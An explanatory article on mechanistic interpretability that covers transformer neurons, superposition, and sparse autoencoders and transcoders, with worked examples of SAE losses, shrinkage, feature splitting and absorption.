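# Sparse autoencoders, circuits and co-activation graphs: three ways to study how neurons are organised in neural networks

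## Neurons and the problem of finding a network's parts

Sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and co-activation graphs are three families of methods for finding which units in a trained neural network work together and what they do. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by breaking its computation into parts. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the data. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read every number in it, but the network's design doesn't show which numbers work together or what any of them is for.

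The obvious candidate for a part is the neuron, a small unit that takes in many numbers and produces one. A large language model has hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. Researchers studying image-recognition networks found many neurons that detect something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. They also found neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, which led much of the field to look for other units, or for groups of neurons.

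### The transformer block and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Finally, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

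Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, for instance from the subject of a sentence to the place where its verb will go. The MLP layer contains the neurons and works on each position separately.

Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that after one block

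new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and builds its account of transformers around it. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, so a neuron in the third block can directly affect one in the thirtieth.

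The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

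### What one neuron computes

In the original transformer, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried replacing this with a product of two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate on the other. This design needs three weight matrices per layer instead of two, so Shazeer kept the total size constant by cutting the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048, in a model whose residual stream had 768 dimensions. The SwiGLU variant lowered the model's log-perplexity, an error measure, from 1.677 to 1.636, though the paper offers no explanation for the improvement. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

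Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the layer out one neuron at a time, which is the most useful form here. Each neuron has three weight vectors, all as long as the residual stream is wide: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. Let x be the residual stream at one token position, after a rescaling step called normalisation. Then

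activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

added to the stream = activation × w

The dot product g · x is a number that is large and positive when x points the same way as g, and negative when it points the opposite way. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth function similar to the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero.

Suppose g · x is 3. Swish turns this into 2.86, and the gate is open. If u · x is 2, the activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 copies of w to the stream. If u · x is −2, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. Now let g · x be −3. Swish gives −0.14, and with u · x at 2 the activation is only about −0.3. The gate mostly settles whether the neuron does anything, and the input projection settles how much and with which sign. ("Mostly", because Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which the small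 negative values of Swish do matter.)

A neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, however complicated the conditions under which it activates. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a vector that the context switches on and scales. Their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gives an example from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 raises the probability of the token "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its vector. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

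What a neuron detects can therefore differ greatly from what it writes, though the two are often related. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights across 12 models and found that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to add more of the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards removing it.

### Why the neuron's coordinates are special

The activations of 2,048 neurons form a list of 2,048 numbers, or a point in a 2,048-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes would give the same point different coordinates, so singling out the neurons' own axes requires an argument.

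The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so the network's behaviour depends on where the axes lie. For example, with two neurons, a ReLU turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same input has the coordinates (1.41, 0). A ReLU applied along these new axes changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes singled out in this way a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. The behaviour of a SwiGLU layer also depends on the axes, because the Swish and the multiplication both work coordinate by coordinate.

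The residual stream has no such operation. Layers read from it and write to it only through matrices, so if we rotated the stream, we could rotate what every layer writes and apply the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it, and the network would compute the same results. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean something. The same is true of an MLP layer's output, which combines the neurons' contributions into one vector in the stream's coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) emphasise this difference between an MLP layer's activations and its outputs because earlier comparisons had used the outputs to represent "neurons".

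Some coordinates of a trained residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary, as the theory holds. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. When they randomly rotated the residual stream of a very similar model and adjusted its matrices to match, its predictions hardly changed. They also trained models with random rotations built in, and these learned as well as ordinary models. Both results suggest that models don't need the outliers. The researchers tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight and so treats the existing axes differently from other directions.

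A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means. It doesn't guarantee an answer.

### Polysemantic neurons

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to several different things is in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers optimised to excite it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and gleaming car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a shared visual property such as shiny roundness. The researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and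 Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which can't be considered individually.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what one takes to be a single concept. The "John" neuron seems incoherent to someone who reads only the texts that activate it, such as those about hacking tools and the Gospels, but coherent to someone who looks at the token it promotes.

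### Superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis that would explain the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using a separate direction for each feature and allowing the directions to overlap. A "feature" is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition.

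The hypothesis relies on the fact that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature will look like slight activity in others. The overlap may still be worthwhile if features are rarely active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues built small networks to test whether training produces such an arrangement. Each network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and is trained to recover the list. It compresses the list by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by the feature's value. It recovers each feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction, adding a constant (the bias) and applying a ReLU.

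Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another, each of length 1:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others −0.5. Leave the bias at zero.

| Active features | Compressed vector | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
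| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the network recovers A perfectly. When A and B are both active, each reads out at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the result is the same as for an empty input.

Whether the triangle is better than leaving out a feature depends on how often two or more features are on together. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), independently, with probability p of being on. Giving A and B a dimension each and always guessing C's average produces an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The two expected errors are equal at p = 1/3, and the triangle's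 is smaller below that. At p = 0.01, it is about 65 times smaller.

The trained networks behaved as expected from this arithmetic. Given five features and two dimensions, they stored only the two most important when features were usually active, and arranged all five in a pentagon when each was active about 5% of the time. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and interfere positively, by about 0.31. A ReLU alone would let this interference through, but the networks learned a slightly negative bias that cuts it off. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say they don't know how much of this carries over to real networks.

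If the two dimensions of the triangle were neurons, both would be polysemantic. The first would respond positively to A and negatively to B and C, and the second would respond in opposite ways to B and C. Rotating the triangle would not help, because two axes can't line up with three directions. Superposition therefore implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

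A network with two features and two neurons might store the features along the diagonals. Each neuron would respond to both features, but the features' directions would be perpendicular, so rotating the axes would recover them exactly. Bricken and colleagues describe a less obvious case. A single neuron is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Its activation is identical for A and B, so no analysis of that activation could separate them.

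The choice of method depends on the cause. Features along the diagonals require a rotation, and features in superposition require a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons, but the on-or-off neuron has lost the distinction altogether. Researchers also disagree about whether superposition is the cause. The early evidence for it in *Zoom In* was a car detector whose signal appeared to spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mainly detect dogs. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and his *Zoom In* co-authors misread that evidence. Other researchers still start from superposition, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

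### Removing a part and measuring the change

Researchers test whether a unit matters by removing it and seeing what happens, a procedure called ablation. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0 and runs the rest of the network as usual. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a dataset.

A neuron's activation might stay near 4 on almost all text and rise to 6 after a plural noun. Later layers would then have been trained with about 4 times the neuron's output vector almost always present. Zero ablation removes this constant part along with the signal about plurals. This may put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the signal. Arora and colleagues give this as the drawback of zero ablation and use mean ablation in their main experiments. Mean ablation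 keeps the constant part and removes the variation, but its effect depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. If every sentence in the dataset had a plural subject, the neuron would stay near 6 and the ablation would remove almost nothing.

Zero ablation remains common because it is simple. Tigges and colleagues used it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs (the experts) and only a few run on any given token. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the others to zero. They did not alter an additional expert that always runs. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

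Loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An ablation might leave that number alone and still rearrange the model's other expectations. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole distribution before and after. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and Q(t) its probability in the ablated one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

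with the sum running over all tokens. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, and the ablated model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, about 0.19. Swapping P and Q gives 0.22, so the order matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

### Three questions about the same network

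Sparse autoencoders offer a way to define a network's units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues replaced 512 neurons with 4,096 such entries in the version they studied most closely. The entries, called features, can serve as the nodes of a graph, but another method has to supply the edges.

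Circuit discovery is the search for the components that cause a given behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features, often with a separate node for each token position, and its directed edges represent one node's causal influence on another. Researchers estimate that influence by ablation, or by patching in a value from a run on a different input.

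Researchers use graph methods to find units that act together, usually without choosing a behaviour to study beforehand. The nodes of a co-activation graph are neurons or features, and an edge records how strongly two of them tend to be active on the same inputs. Researchers then look for communities, which are groups of nodes more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the graph. A related paper, *Hedonic Neurons*, instead groups neurons by their joint effect, placing neurons together when removing them all at once changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately.

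## How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary of features

In the triangle example of superposition, the three directions were known. In a real model, researchers have only the activations and must work out both the directions and how much of each is present on each input. When there are more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a sum of directions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to favour sums that use few directions, on the assumption that only a few are present at a time.

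### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns a vector x of n activations into m feature activations, with m usually much larger than n. Its decoder uses those features to rebuild x. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e contains one row of weights per feature, W_d contains one column per feature, which is the feature's direction, and b_e and b_d are biases. The feature's activation determines how much of its direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. Each feature therefore works much like a ReLU neuron. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms might extract features that the model's own layers could not.

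Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the following loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the feature activations, and λ sets its weight. Neither term rewards features for being meaningful to people. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a low loss does not show whether the features match some real structure in the model.

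The L1 penalty also requires a limit on the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise the SAE could halve every feature activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues fixed each column's length at 1.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary consists of the triangle's directions A, B and C. The encoder's rows equal these directions, the biases are zero and λ is 0.4. On some token, the neurons have activations of 2 and 0.2.

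| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (2, 0.2) | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.83 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.17 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies direction A by 2, so the reconstruction is (2, 0). It misses the second neuron's activation by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. The penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.84.

A different encoder could rebuild the activations exactly, using 2.12 of A and 0.23 of B, but the penalty would rise to 0.94. The loss is therefore lower for a slightly wrong reconstruction from one feature than for an exact one from two.

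The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are present, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. If feature A's activation falls from 2 to 1.8, the squared error rises to 0.08 but the penalty falls to 0.72, and the loss drops to 0.80. An encoder bias of −0.2 is enough to cause this reduction. More generally, lowering the activation by s adds s² to the error and reduces the penalty by λs, so the loss here is lowest when s is λ/2, however strong the feature is.

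### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

Researchers call this effect shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested for it by keeping each SAE's active features fixed and readjusting only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. Anyone who ranks an L1 dictionary's features by strength, or sets an alarm threshold, is therefore using values that are too low.

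*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed dropping the penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With k = 1, the example's encoder keeps A at 2 and the loss is 0.04. Lowering A would increase the loss. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try different values of λ.

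The drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of features, whether the token is a comma or a word with several meanings. A variant called BatchTopK instead fixes the total for a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more features than others. The choice of k can greatly affect the results. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

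JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose a feature's value before the nonlinearity is 2 when the feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU would need a bias of −0.3 to remove the false activation, which would also reduce the 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero and keeps the 2 unchanged.

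The loss for a JumpReLU SAE penalises the number of active features (the L0 penalty) instead of the sum of their activations, so lowering an activation from 2 to 1.8 does not reduce the penalty. This count is hard to train on because changing a threshold slightly usually switches no feature on or off, so the gradient that training relies on is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average loss over many inputs. Raising a feature's threshold slightly switches the feature off on the few inputs where its value was just above the threshold, which increases the error and reduces the count. They estimate both effects from the inputs where the feature's value falls in a narrow window around the threshold.

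On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same average number of active features, and often slightly better. Randomly chosen features from the two kinds of SAE were about equally interpretable.

In large dictionaries, another problem is that many features stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could end up dead. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by starting the encoder and decoder with matching weights and adding a loss term that trains dead features to account for the remaining error.

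### What a feature shows about neurons

When an SAE trains on a layer's neuron activations, each decoder direction has one entry per neuron. These entries show which neurons a feature is spread over, and with what signs. In the example, direction B is (−0.5, 0.87), so feature B stands for a pattern in which the first neuron is low and the second is high.

One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature's direction has 27 entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three with the largest absolute values are negative. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone who looked through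 the neurons one by one would probably never have noticed that the model represents Arabic script.

Most features seem to be spread out like this, at least in small models. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model. In this SAE, 4% of the decoder directions corresponded closely to a single neuron, another 4% to a combination of two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% involved many neurons.

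The encoder's weights determine when a feature activates. Nanda found that they often point in a different direction from the decoder's, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues observed that when several features have similar decoder directions, their encoder weights tilt away from one another, which helps the SAE tell the features apart.

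None of this applies to an SAE trained on the residual stream or on an MLP layer's output. The entries of its decoder directions correspond to the stream's coordinates, not to neurons. One can still calculate how far each neuron's output vector points along a feature's direction. But attention heads and the neurons of every earlier layer also write to the stream, so this gives a long list of possible contributors without showing which ones matter on a given input.

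### *Towards Monosemanticity*

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues made an early case for preferring features to neurons. They trained a transformer with a single block and 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 features, as many as there were neurons, to 131,072.

One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each, Jermyn looked for an interpretation that fitted both the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted, and awarded up to 14 points for confidence, consistency and specificity. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you see only the examples that activate them most. Jermyn scored 412 slices of this range from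 162 features and neurons.

The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form a guess about it, while the median slice of a feature's range scored 12.

That gap is very large, and one rater's taste probably doesn't explain all of it. But the only rater was also an author, and the researchers had already excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they were dead or almost never active. The neurons also came from a tiny model, and researchers now dispute whether neurons in larger models are as hard to interpret.

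To measure how much of the layer's function the features capture, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. These preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the model's loss, and an SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

Percentages like these depend heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4's residual stream, and it preserved 98.2% by the same kind of measure. But setting the whole residual stream to zero destroys a model's performance, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. They therefore also estimated how much training compute a model would need to perform as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructions in place, and found that it was about 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

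### Describing and scoring features automatically

Nobody can read through the examples for millions of features, so researchers have language models do it. They run a large body of text through the model being studied and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they then show a language model some of the passages that activate it, usually with the active tokens marked, and ask it to briefly describe what the passages have in common.

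The next step is to check the description on new text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain the main methods in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In simulation, a language model uses only the description to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token. Detection takes less compute, since the model only has to predict whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether the feature activates on a marked token in the passage.

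Bricken and colleagues used simulation, with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the language model. They gave Claude up to 49 short passages for each feature, and it wrote a description. In a new conversation, Claude used the description to predict each token's activation in about 60 other passages, on a scale from 0 to 9. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and it was clearly higher for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens each feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

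A high score can be misleading. When Bricken and colleagues scrambled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result, its features got a higher median simulation score than those from the original transformer. Many of them responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe and predict. Descriptions can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" scores well because the score depends mostly on catching the true cases and drops little for false ones.

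The remedy is to test descriptions on near misses, such as "stop" in other phrases. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence for a description, correct predictions on unseen text as moderate evidence, and predictions that hold up against near misses and similar features as stronger evidence. They also distinguish descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what it contributes to the output. The two can differ greatly, as they did for the "John" neuron in Llama.

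A low score is also ambiguous, because either the feature or the description could be at fault. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by not using descriptions. In their intruder test, the judge sees five short passages and has to pick the odd one out. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

They tried this on 56 features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, and acted as the human judges themselves. They picked the right passage 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the feature was most active. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model can plausibly replace people as judges.

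In a variation of the test, the same feature was active in all five passages, but at a different strength in one, the intruder. If features were only on or off, the judge could only guess which passage was the intruder. When four passages came from the top tenth of activations and the intruder from the bottom tenth, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found it 51% of the time. Weak activations of a feature therefore often mean something different from strong ones, or have no clear meaning.

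Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that takes much less compute, using a small model to measure whether passages that activate a feature are more similar to one another than to other passages. It did little better than chance except for the strongest activations, perhaps because it compares whole passages and takes little account of the token on which the feature is active.

The intruder test also has a weakness, because the intruder is chosen without regard to its similarity to the other four passages and will usually differ from them in many ways. A judge could do well on the "don't stop" feature by noticing the word "stop", without learning that the feature ignores most uses of it.

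### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output breaks that output into features, but it contains no information about how the layer arrived at it. A transcoder addresses this by imitating the layer. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but it receives the layer's input and tries to predict the layer's output. With x as the input, the error term in its loss is

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖²

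where x̂ is now the transcoder's prediction of the output. The transcoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, and only a few are active at a time. Each feature has an input direction that determines when it activates and an output direction that it adds to the stream, so a transcoder is in effect a wider and sparser replacement for the layer. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2*, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers become linear if one holds the attention patterns fixed, which makes the features convenient for tracing circuits.

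Transcoders have two common extensions. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that maps the input directly to the output. This matrix handles the linear part of the layer's computation and leaves the rest to the features. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of many MLP layers together, so one feature can represent something that several layers build up jointly.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared transcoders and SAEs on models from the Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from 40 passages, and the descriptions of transcoder features scored higher on both detection and fuzzing. They also stayed more accurate for weak activations. This suggests that transcoder features are easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the neurons carry out the same steps as the transcoder, which learns only from the layer's inputs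 and outputs. Its directions, like those of a residual-stream SAE, aren't defined in terms of neurons.

### Open dictionaries in 2026

Training a dictionary for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers use published ones. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring these dictionaries, hosts them for models including Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and GPT-2 small.

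Gemma Scope 2 is the most varied of the large collections, covering five sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and skip transcoders for every MLP layer. They added cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team also said it had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

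Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models. It covers every layer, but only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba group, describes JumpReLU SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For the two smaller models, the SAEs cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The group promised to publish the weights within months.

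None of these three collections includes SAEs trained on neuron activations, like those in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Users can look up what a feature responds to and what it promotes, but not which neurons it is spread over.

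## Whether SAE features are the network's own units

People who use sparse autoencoders often treat the features as the units the network itself computes with. The autoencoder's dictionary rebuilds the network's activations from a few features at a time, and many of those features have an obvious meaning. They argue that this would be a strange coincidence if the dictionary had nothing to do with how the network works.

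The argument that SAE features are the network's own units can fail in several ways. The dictionary may leave out something the network needs. Many different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations about equally well, and they can't all list the network's units. Entries may look meaningful because they match patterns in the text, whether or not the network uses those patterns. If the features are the network's units, they should also be good for detecting and changing what the model represents, which researchers can test by comparing them with simpler tools.

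### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers often report "loss recovered", which compares the damage done by the reconstructions with the damage done by zero ablation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_intact is the model's usual loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstructions in place, and L_zero its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, zeroing the activations adds 10 to the loss and the SAE avoids 9.5 of that, so it recovers 95%. A much weaker model with a loss of 2.5 would get the same score. That is why the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues could score 98.2% and still leave GPT-4 performing like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced that SAE, suggests that fully mapping a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

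Adding more features might not eliminate an SAE's reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of increasingly large dictionaries, the fit improved substantially once they allowed for some error that remains at any size. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* divides the unexplained part of Gemma's activations into features missing from the dictionary, linear error and nonlinear error. Only the missing features are obvious candidates for a larger dictionary to capture. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs of different sizes and sparsities reconstruct largely the same tokens badly. Engels suspects that the missing parts are active on most inputs, so a method designed to find rarely active features would overlook them.

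Engels also froze the SAE and retrained the rest of the model to work with it, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. This makes the SAE easier to use, but its features then describe a model that has adapted to them.

Even a perfect reconstruction would be little evidence that SAE features are the network's own units. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild each activation from a single entry by having one entry for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

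### Feature splitting

The method does not determine how large a dictionary should be. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to nearly 100,000 features. In a larger dictionary, separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a single feature for mathematics, which researchers call feature splitting.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using a simple task with clear right answers, identifying the first letter of a token. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One of these SAEs had two features for tokens starting with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the uppercase. To count such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature clearly improved the classifier, they treated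 it as part of a split. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

Splitting does no harm if you only want to know what the model distinguishes, since both L features are easy to recognise. It fits less well with the claim that features are the network's own units, because the number of units then depends on settings the researcher chose. Chanin and colleagues also mention work in which an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

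### Absorption

A more serious problem arises when one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction t, perpendicular to s and also of length 1. The activation is s on the token "sun" and s + t on the token "short". Compare two dictionaries, both with columns of length 1:

| Dictionary | "sun" | "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
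|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 of s | 1 of s, 1 of t | 2λ |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 of s | 1.41 of (s + t)/√2 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly, but the second has a lower penalty because it needs only one active feature for "short". Its encoder weights for the first feature have to be s − t, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The first feature therefore seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on "short", because the second feature has absorbed that case. This works only because "short" always starts with S. If t could occur alone, the second feature would wrongly add s.

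Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features were active independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one was active only if another was, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

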